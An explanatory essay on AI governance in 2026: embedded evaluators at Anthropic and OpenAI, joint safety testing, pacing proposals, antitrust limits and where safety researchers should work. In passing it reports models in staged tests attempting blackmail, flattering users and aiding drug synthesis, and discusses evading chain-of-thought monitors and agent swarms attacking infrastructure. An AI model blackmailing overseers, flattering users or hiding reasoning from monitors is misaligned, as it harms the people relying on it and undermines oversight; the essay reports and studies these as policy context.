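Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company's safeguards are weak and cites ten pieces of evidence, and the company removes eight. Under the terms of OpenAI's pilot, readers would have seen the other two and might not have known that any were missing. Under later terms, evaluators can let readers know that the remaining evidence isn't the whole case. At Anthropic, METR can say that the company removed evidence and whether it had a good reason. At OpenAI, Apollo can explain how much the removals weaken its case against the company's safeguards.

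In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought a large say over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, though Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The companies and reviewers found this hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a warning sign. For example, if a company invented a design that let a model do most of its reasoning without writing it down, rivals would want to copy it. Evaluators would also want to know about it, because many safety monitors read what a model writes.

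That makes Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture its most awkward limit. The company worries about leaks, since METR also works with its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. But Anthropic makes that decision, and METR may not know enough about the architecture to argue that a particular detail matters.

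### Can employees speak freely?

Evaluators often learn where to look by talking to staff. An engineer may know that a test failed twice before it passed, or that a team stopped using a monitor because it raised too many alarms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

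Anthropic and OpenAI have very different rules about what staff can tell outside researchers. Anthropic's staff can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). At OpenAI, Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI has to approve them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before they can have a substantive conversation, so that employee can't quietly report something a manager would rather hide.

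Apollo has to confirm what employees say before publishing it, and asking OpenAI for confirmation might expose the source. If only three engineers know about a failed test, OpenAI can probably guess who mentioned it. This could discourage even approved staff from talking.

Before OpenAI signed these agreements, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals may have made interviews with staff less useful, whatever the reason for them. METR has proposed that developers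 let evaluators interview staff in private, which would help.

### Can evaluators afford to annoy the company?

METR's experience at Anthropic is some evidence against Bak-Coleman's worry that evaluators would soften their findings to get invited back. METR publicly criticised the company's risk report in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. Perhaps Anthropic wanted a reviewer whom outsiders would believe, and a record of criticism makes a reviewer more credible. But this is one company and one evaluator, and METR was criticising the quality of an argument. Nobody yet knows how a company would treat an evaluator whose report stopped a profitable release.

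Money can create the same pressure. Anthropic says a frontier evaluator should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet that standard, but it's less clear whether Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, does. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture could easily survive losing one client, but a damaging report would probably still matter to the people who run the joint business.

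Evaluators that refuse company money need another source of funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a workable way to fund themselves. Donations protect METR from company pressure, but they may not pay for a permanent team at every developer.

A company can also try to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, though he thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work can still make models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an inspection.

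People also move from outside evaluators to AI companies. Karnofsky, for example, worked with METR before he joined Anthropic. An evaluator who hopes to make a similar move has a personal reason to stay on good terms with the company. A waiting period before evaluators could take such jobs would weaken that incentive, but it might also make recruiting harder for small non-profits.

The companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. METR limits this risk by keeping the team's work at Anthropic separate from its other projects, and even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on something else. The precaution is sensible, particularly now that METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, but it means the team's six members can't show their evidence to some of the colleagues best able to spot a mistake.

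### How much can six people check?

Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so each member of METR's six-person team would have to keep up with the work of over 800 people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time reading internal documents, with little left for their own tests. Other security specialists were more positive, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

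Krell's point is partly about sampling. Suppose a company does 200 training and research runs in a year, and four of them contain a serious problem. If evaluators pick ten runs at random, they have only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the four. If they could examine 100, the chance would be 94%. So when a small team finds nothing, we learn very little about the rest of the company. But a problem it does find is just as real as one found by a larger team.

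Evaluators can improve these odds by choosing where to look. One tip from an engineer may be worth more than dozens of randomly chosen runs, which is another reason the rules on talking to staff matter so much. A narrow question also helps. METR's team at OpenAI will start with a single run, which it can examine much more closely than it could the whole company. But readers may take a clean result for that run as approval of everything else. METR has had to correct this impression before, when people assumed that it officially oversaw all the labs and would speak up if it saw anything alarming.

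### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, so regulators send people in to find dangerous decisions before they hurt the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the largest difference is in what each group can force a company to do.

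American bank examiners don't need a bank's permission to enter. Mondaq's *Agencies Propose Revisions To Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* explains that federal law generally requires a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller, healthy banks. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their evaluators and agreed to let them in. The White House Accord can't force them to continue, so a company that withdrew would mainly risk its reputation.

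Bank examiners can also insist on seeing secret information. *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, July 2026) describes extra precautions for material such as plans of a bank's computer network. Examiners may read it at the bank without copying it to government systems, but they keep access to it throughout the examination. A bank can't simply withhold what they ask for, according to Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*. By contrast, OpenAI can withhold some information from Apollo, and Anthropic can keep its architecture from METR.

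The banks' worry about security was reasonable. In 2025, one of the regulators told Congress that an intruder had got into its email accounts and exposed sensitive information about banks. The regulators responded by changing where examiners read such material. AI companies could do the same more often, and OpenAI's pilot already kept the evaluators' devices on the premises. Restricting where evaluators read wouldn't stop one from remembering a secret and taking it to a rival, but it weakens the argument for withholding a whole category of information.

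If bank examiners find a problem, they can formally notify the bank that it must address it urgently, and regulators can take enforcement action. METR can warn Anthropic and publish what it found, but it can't order the company to fix a safeguard or delay a model. Its influence depends on whether executives, customers, investors or legislators care about what it publishes.

Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision, however. Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) noted that supervisory failures contributed to the collapse of three American lenders in 2023. By 2025, regulators were postponing or cancelling some examinations and sending fewer formal notices. They had also cut staff, leaving fewer experienced examiners, according to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*. An AI inspectorate with the same powers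 could also become ineffective if a government decided not to use them.

The AI evaluators also have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings the public rarely learns because bank supervision is confidential. METR can publish its criticism of Anthropic while others still have time to act on it. A public AI regulator would be stronger if it kept that right.

### Did Altman keep his promise?

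On 12 September, Altman matched Amodei's pledge and said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The phrase is vague because employees of a large company can't see everything. A fair reading is that evaluators would get roughly the same access as an employee doing similar safety work. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to that, apart from the excluded categories.

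OpenAI's terms are much narrower, and most employees would find it hard to do their jobs under them. Apollo's team can investigate only agreed questions about agreed models and needs approval for its interviews. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI says it is giving assessors "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. It told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

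Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the Accord but don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the pledge, which he took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. He was still glad about the agreements because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and valuable questions without being forced to. He hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised. Apollo likewise called its project a first step towards broader rights.

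OpenAI's reply explains why it might start small, but it doesn't show that the November terms amount to employee-like access. The lack of standards is a weak excuse for limiting interviews, since Anthropic had announced much freer interviews a month earlier. OpenAI could bring its terms much closer to employee-like access by letting assessors speak privately to any employee who is willing.

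## Can rival companies cooperate on safety, and agree to slow down?

An embedded evaluator gives outsiders a view into one company. Cooperation between companies is harder because they compete for customers. They have still worked together on safety since 2023, mostly in ways that don't slow any of them down. In the second half of 2026, several of their leaders called for slowing down together, but by early December they hadn't agreed on how, and American competition law might forbid such an agreement.

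### Cooperation that leaves the race alone

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Staff from member companies compare ways of testing for dangerous capabilities and publish guidance on them. Together with donors such as Jaan Tallinn, the founders also put up more than $10 million for outside safety research.

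In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and safeguards, attempts to misuse the models, and worrying new capabilities. Suppose a tester at Google finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The same prompt may work on Claude or ChatGPT, so a warning helps Anthropic and OpenAI fix the weakness. Google loses little by sending it. Few customers choose a chatbot for how well it resists this kind of misuse, and an attack using any company's model would hurt the whole industry. Google doesn't need to trust its rivals much, because the warning is worth sending even if they never send one back.

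The same reasoning explains why the Forum does so little about the race. Its members can share warnings without delaying any products. They decide for themselves what to share, outsiders can't see how much they have shared, and neither xAI nor the Chinese developers belonged to the Forum when it announced the agreement.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each gave the other access through its ordinary developer API and relaxed some of the filters around its models so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used tests its own staff had built, and both published their results on 27 August.

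OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but that attempts to bypass their safeguards succeeded more often than with o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most simulated situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much worse when testers posed as criminals, and sometimes gave detailed help with drug synthesis or planning an attack. All the models except o3 flattered users to some degree. All the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the person in charge when a staged scenario gave them a strong reason and an easy opportunity.

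The exercise showed that rivals can publish unwelcome findings about each other without falling out, and Anthropic reported that a competitor's model had done well compared with its own. But Anthropic warned that the comparison wasn't like-for-like, because each company knew its own models far better. Neither company saw the other's training records. The models were already on sale, so a bad result couldn't stop a release. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 three weeks before the findings came out.

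Commercial relations got worse in the meantime. At the start of August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety tests. So the two companies could compete for customers and still cooperate on safety, as long as cooperating didn't slow either of them down.

### A letter from the staff

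In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories by its own count. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

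They didn't ask for a pause, and they didn't say what the tools would be. One might be a way to check whether a rival is secretly conducting a forbidden training run. Without something like that, a government that wanted to slow the field quickly couldn't tell whether anyone had obeyed.

The signatories included Dario Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. (Guidelight is the organisation whose independence Bak-Coleman questions.)

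Signatories could add personal comments, and some of them disagree widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it if they want to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

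The statement only asked for the option to slow down, so people who want to slow down now and people who doubt that it would ever help could both sign. It is therefore weak evidence that the 1,171 employees who signed would support any particular limit. Schulman gave a better reason to value the statement when he said it helps create common knowledge. In a stag hunt, a company takes care only if it expects its rival to, and it can more easily expect that of a rival whose chief scientist has publicly said that everyone may need to slow down.

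### Three steps and a voluntary accord

On 12 September, Amodei turned the general idea into a plan with three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they were, while training and technical progress continued.

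Amodei also explained why he changed his mind about timing. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act on their own or deceive anyone well. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore thinks the benefit of a year's delay has grown from almost nothing in 2023 to a lot now, whereas the earlier illustration assumed that each year of delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by the same 2 percentage points.

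He also feared another attack like the one on Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Altman replied within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported, and Hassabis supported the general direction. But none of them named a pace, a start date or a penalty. Amodei had warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

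On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the first joint document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

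The accord is progress on checking what companies do, since Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. But its signatories didn't agree to slow development. A company could pass every audit, keep every control in place and still start its largest training run without delay.

### Two plans on the same day

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei and OpenAI each published a fuller proposal. Amodei set out five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes at length:

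1. Companies must assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and must report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, must test frontier models, and the government can block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer must accept embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access.
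4. A much more capable model must wait before it helps build its successors.
5. The law must limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains the last two in more detail. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, an expert agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. To control the overall pace, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A company couldn't train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety had improved to match. He wants an expert agency to set the thresholds and proposes no figures.

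Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, instead want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models improve.

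| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Standards shared by developers |
| What it limits | Capability that outruns safety, and the use of new models to build stronger ones | Capability relative to people |
| How to measure capability | Thresholds from an expert agency | Perplexity and other evaluations |
| First limit | No figure | No figure |
| Who checks | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
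| What follows a breach | The government can block training, internal use or release | Not specified |

The plans differ most on enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say who would check that companies follow the rules or what would happen to one that didn't. Amodei wants government to handle both, because "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. On X, Altman called his proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

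OpenAI addresses a danger that Amodei's plan largely leaves out. If a model were far more capable than any human scientist but passed every alignment test and had excellent safeguards, its developer could probably go ahead under Amodei's thresholds, because safety had kept up. Altman and Brockman would still hesitate, since they think people might lose control of a model vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. Their limit depends partly on what people can understand, so better alignment alone wouldn't always justify raising it.

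#### Can perplexity measure the limit?

Any agreed limit needs a measurement that rivals accept. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has begun publishing its own scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that gives the right piece a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2, so lower scores are better.

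Perplexity improves smoothly, and a company can calculate it without elaborate tests. But rivals would have to use the same text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it into pieces. They would also have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would score too well. And later training could make a model much better at hacking while hardly changing its perplexity.

Comparing models with people is even harder. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting text than even a small version of GPT-3, which was not superintelligent. Perplexity can help rank models against each other, but it can't measure how far a model is above a human. OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations, and most of the difficulty is in choosing them.

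#### Would Amodei's plan be strict enough?

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the five principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. The large companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test changes little unless somebody has to act on a bad result. Amodei proposes letting the government block a model, through a well-defined process that prevents officials from deciding secretly or arbitrarily. But nobody has written down the thresholds yet, so neither companies nor officials can say which models the government would have blocked this year.

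Some politicians think pacing is the wrong aim. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether he disagrees with the ban's supporters about China's likely compliance or about whether anyone should build superintelligence soon.

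### Why does antitrust law get in the way?

A company that slows down on its own breaks no competition law. The trouble starts when it agrees to do so with a rival.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, has banned agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890. For example, if the only three bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes scarce and they can all charge more. No bakery could do this alone, because its customers would go to the other two. An agreement to delay better products works in much the same way. Customers keep paying for the old version, and no company has to worry that a rival will release a better one first.

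American courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, however good their reasons. The courts judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses a lawsuit can owe three times the damage it caused, and executives who fix prices can go to prison.

Arguing that an agreement improves safety is a poor defence under American antitrust law. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and anyone who wanted an exception for an industry had to ask Congress. An AI company that told a judge its pact with rivals was preventing a catastrophe would get the same answer.

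Courts and officials have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between rivals. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers over an alleged agreement to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers, who had presented their arrangement as joint research on cleaner cars, settled without admitting guilt. If the government was right, they used cooperation on a safety problem to avoid competing to solve it.

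#### A standard is different from a delay

If three AI companies agree not to release a new model before 1 March, they limit output, and a company that finishes its safeguards in December gains nothing by being early. If they instead agree to release a model only after it has resisted a published set of attacks, a company that is ready in December can launch then. The three still compete, and good safety work gives a company an advantage.

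Courts are much more tolerant of standards than of delays, but a standard can hide an agreement to delay. If the companies know that nobody can pass the test before March, they have in effect agreed to wait until March. A group can also write a standard to keep a rival out. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to vote down a competing plastic pipe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to them, even though the vote was nominally about safety.

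The table ranks several kinds of cooperation from safest to riskiest under American law. The ranking is rough because much depends on the details.

| What rivals do together | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a law | None until Congress acts | Very low, because the Constitution protects petitioning |
| Share attacks on models and ways to test safety | Each still decides when to release | Low |
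| Adopt a safety test from an open standards body | A company with good safeguards can still be first | Low if the process is fair |
| Tell each other their training and release schedules | Each can match the others' pace without a formal deal | High |
| Agree on release dates or a maximum capability | Customers wait longer for better models | Highest, unless a law supports it |

The order roughly matches what the economic models suggested about which information rivals can safely share. If an outside evaluator reported only whether each company was keeping to an agreed pace, their schedules would stay private. That would remove one antitrust problem, but the companies would still have agreed to limit output.

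#### A lawsuit after six days

The legal risk is already real. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, a plaintiff named Buist sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) over an alleged pact to slow development, according to Hetzscholdt (2026) in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*. By then, several chief executives had publicly endorsed the same idea.

Public agreement about what would be good for the world isn't necessarily an agreement to act, and courts usually need more than similar conduct by rivals to find an illegal agreement. The first training pauses of 2026 probably overlapped. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, a month before its separate September pause, and Anthropic announced one about two weeks later. The companies seem to have slowed down without telling each other, which made the pauses legally safer but meant that neither company could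 rely on the other. Antitrust law therefore discourages companies in a stag hunt from giving each other the assurance that would make them willing to slow down.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging," the administration means that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors.

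In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Nicholas Felstead argues for clearer permission to cooperate, because fear of antitrust action may stop companies from working together even when it would clearly do good. Joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could raise questions about whether companies are limiting output or dividing up a market. He considers reforms that would keep the core of competition law but create safe harbours, which are descriptions of conduct that the authorities promise in advance not to punish. A company's lawyer could then approve a joint safety test without having to guess how a court might later rule.

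Vague rules also mostly deter the companies that care about safety. Their lawyers may forbid a useful meeting, which a company that doesn't care about safety wouldn't have attended anyway. In December 2024, the federal agencies added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. Their suspicion is reasonable, because under a broad exemption, companies that could legally discuss how fast to develop could also discuss which customers to serve first and how much to charge them. Outsiders would struggle to tell a delay for safety from one that let the companies earn more from existing models.

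Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is less hostile to the companies but also thinks they have more freedom than the debate suggests. He says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. For instance, the Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue, but its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs like Buist. The Defense Production Act can give more protection to companies that make a voluntary agreement under government supervision.

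Specialists haven't settled the question. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether competitors who slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection, or whether existing principles are enough to identify the genuine cases.

The answer probably depends on the kind of cooperation. Companies that share warnings and tests seem to need guidance at most. Companies that agree on a maximum capability do need protection, and OpenAI's proposal comes closest to that. Amodei's law would avoid much of the problem, because if Congress sets the pace, each company can obey the law without making a deal with its rivals. An exemption matters most if companies want to slow down before Congress acts, but that is also when the public has the least assurance about what else they are agreeing to.

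### Are the leaders trying to shut others out?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules written, or applied, for its own benefit. Since at least October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has accused Anthropic of seeking it. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of a new body to test models before release, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a piece on a partisan site, quotes him predicting that models would wait in line for their tests and that China would win.

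Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. He called the proposed duties "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models, and said they couldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes him.

The argument about fixed costs is generally sound. Suppose audits, evaluators and reports cost a company $50 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, but a start-up with $100 million would spend half. The start-up might give up or sell itself to the larger company.

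Amodei tries to avoid this by applying his law only to frontier developers. A firm that adapts a small model to handle insurance claims wouldn't pay anything, and the queue for tests would be short if only a few companies had to take them. Some safety advocates instead answer Sacks by saying that small models are dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. But that argument supports extending the rules to many of the firms Sacks wants to protect, which makes his worry about costs more serious.

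Other parts of the plan don't look like capture. Limits on capability affect the leaders first, and a company a year behind could use the time to catch up. Amodei also rejects two things that large companies often want from a federal law. He wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

Companies' private actions may reveal more than their essays. If Wiblin read the leaked draft correctly, the bill Anthropic was quietly circulating would have made it extremely hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run, whereas Amodei's second principle would give the government that power. Legislators who want to know which position Anthropic really supports can watch which one its lobbyists defend when Congress starts drafting.

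The two sides also mix up motive and effect. Anthropic could profit from a rule that prevents a disaster, or sincerely support one that crushes start-ups. Sacks has interests too, since venture capitalists who back start-ups tend to gain from light regulation. More useful questions are who would have to pay, how large a company must be before the law applies, and whether a newcomer could meet the requirements.

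Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a separate objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He thinks Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. A defined process, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit what those officials could do, but they would also give a company more ways to delay a decision about a model it was already using.

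### Who would stay outside?

A voluntary agreement doesn't bind anyone who doesn't sign it, and the companies that signed the accord are still moving at different speeds. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back models. Hassabis has backed pacing since September, so either Google thinks its releases are compatible with pacing, or his public support hasn't yet affected its schedule.

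Only a law could bind every American developer. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have called AI regulation a priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Democrats would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would join the Democrats. Ya Libnan noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

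American law can't make Chinese developers slow down. Amodei says the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves little room for a long delay. How long the American companies could delay and still stay ahead depends on how fast the Chinese companies keep moving.

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese companies, and both have been progressing at the same speed. The American companies then slow to two-thirds of that speed, so work that would have taken two years takes three. This gives safety researchers the extra year that Amodei wants. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they gain 12 months over those three years and end up three months ahead. But if they move at 91% of their earlier speed or less, they don't overtake the American companies. These numbers are invented, but they show that the United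 States could stay ahead if China slowed much less than it did, whether by choice or because China had trouble keeping up its pace.

To create that trouble, Amodei proposes strict controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, an end to remote Chinese use of American data centres, better protection against theft, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further on its own after catching up. If Chinese companies progress partly by copying American ones, they would also slow down when the American companies did, and the calculation above is too pessimistic.

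These measures could make an agreement with China harder to reach. The United States would be asking China to trust it about AI safety while trying to cut off China's supply of chips. Amodei thinks the United States can do both, and his third step combines talks with export controls. A Chinese official might reasonably suspect that the slowdown was meant to last only until the controls had worked. But the controls might also give China a reason to negotiate.

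Some diplomacy has begun. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 30 November Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. A hotline lets one government warn another about an accident, but it doesn't show how fast the other country's developers are moving. Any pact that limits the speed of development would need verification tools like those *Pacing the Frontier* called for in July.

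## Should a safety researcher join a company, stay outside, or oppose it?

A safety researcher can choose where to work, even though she can't make Congress pass Amodei's law or persuade China to slow down. She has three broad options. She can join a developer and build safeguards there. She can check developers from outside, as METR does, and publish what she finds. Or she can campaign so that careless developers face tougher legal penalties or more public anger.

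Suppose a developer runs thousands of AI agents on its own network without monitoring them properly. An employee can write a monitor and bring what it catches to the meeting where managers decide whether to launch. She can also refuse to sign the risk report, or resign. An outside evaluator can't install a monitor, but if he publishes a finding that the agents are poorly monitored, customers and legislators have more reason to believe him than the company. A campaigner may never hear about these agents, but she can still win a law that requires every developer to monitor its own, so the company's rivals have to pay for monitoring too.

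### The case for ten people

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research makes the best argument for joining a company one doesn't trust. He imagines a rushed developer that sometimes mentions the risks of AI but doesn't take the danger of misaligned models seriously. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital and keep their jobs only as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them.

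That limits what they can build. Shlegeris sometimes pictures the ten with 3% of the company's computing power, and he expects the company to drop any safeguard that makes other people's work harder. A rule that engineers must get approval before they start an agent wouldn't last long, but a program that reads the agents' logs afterwards might, because the ten can run it themselves. They could also collect evidence of danger to persuade colleagues, and do alignment research.

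He thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, partly because a much larger number of worried people outside the company could design safeguards that the ten could implement with few resources. If the careless company had a clear lead, its more careful rivals should perhaps prioritize research that the leader could adopt over reducing the risks from their own models.

One more safety researcher matters most where there are few already. Suppose each researcher has an independent 10% chance of spotting a particular fatal flaw. Ten researchers would find it 65% of the time, an eleventh would raise that to 69%, and a hundred-and-first would add almost nothing. Real researchers aren't this interchangeable, but Shlegeris gives similar advice. He usually tells people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, but thinks one more person putting safeguards in place at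 Anthropic makes much less difference.

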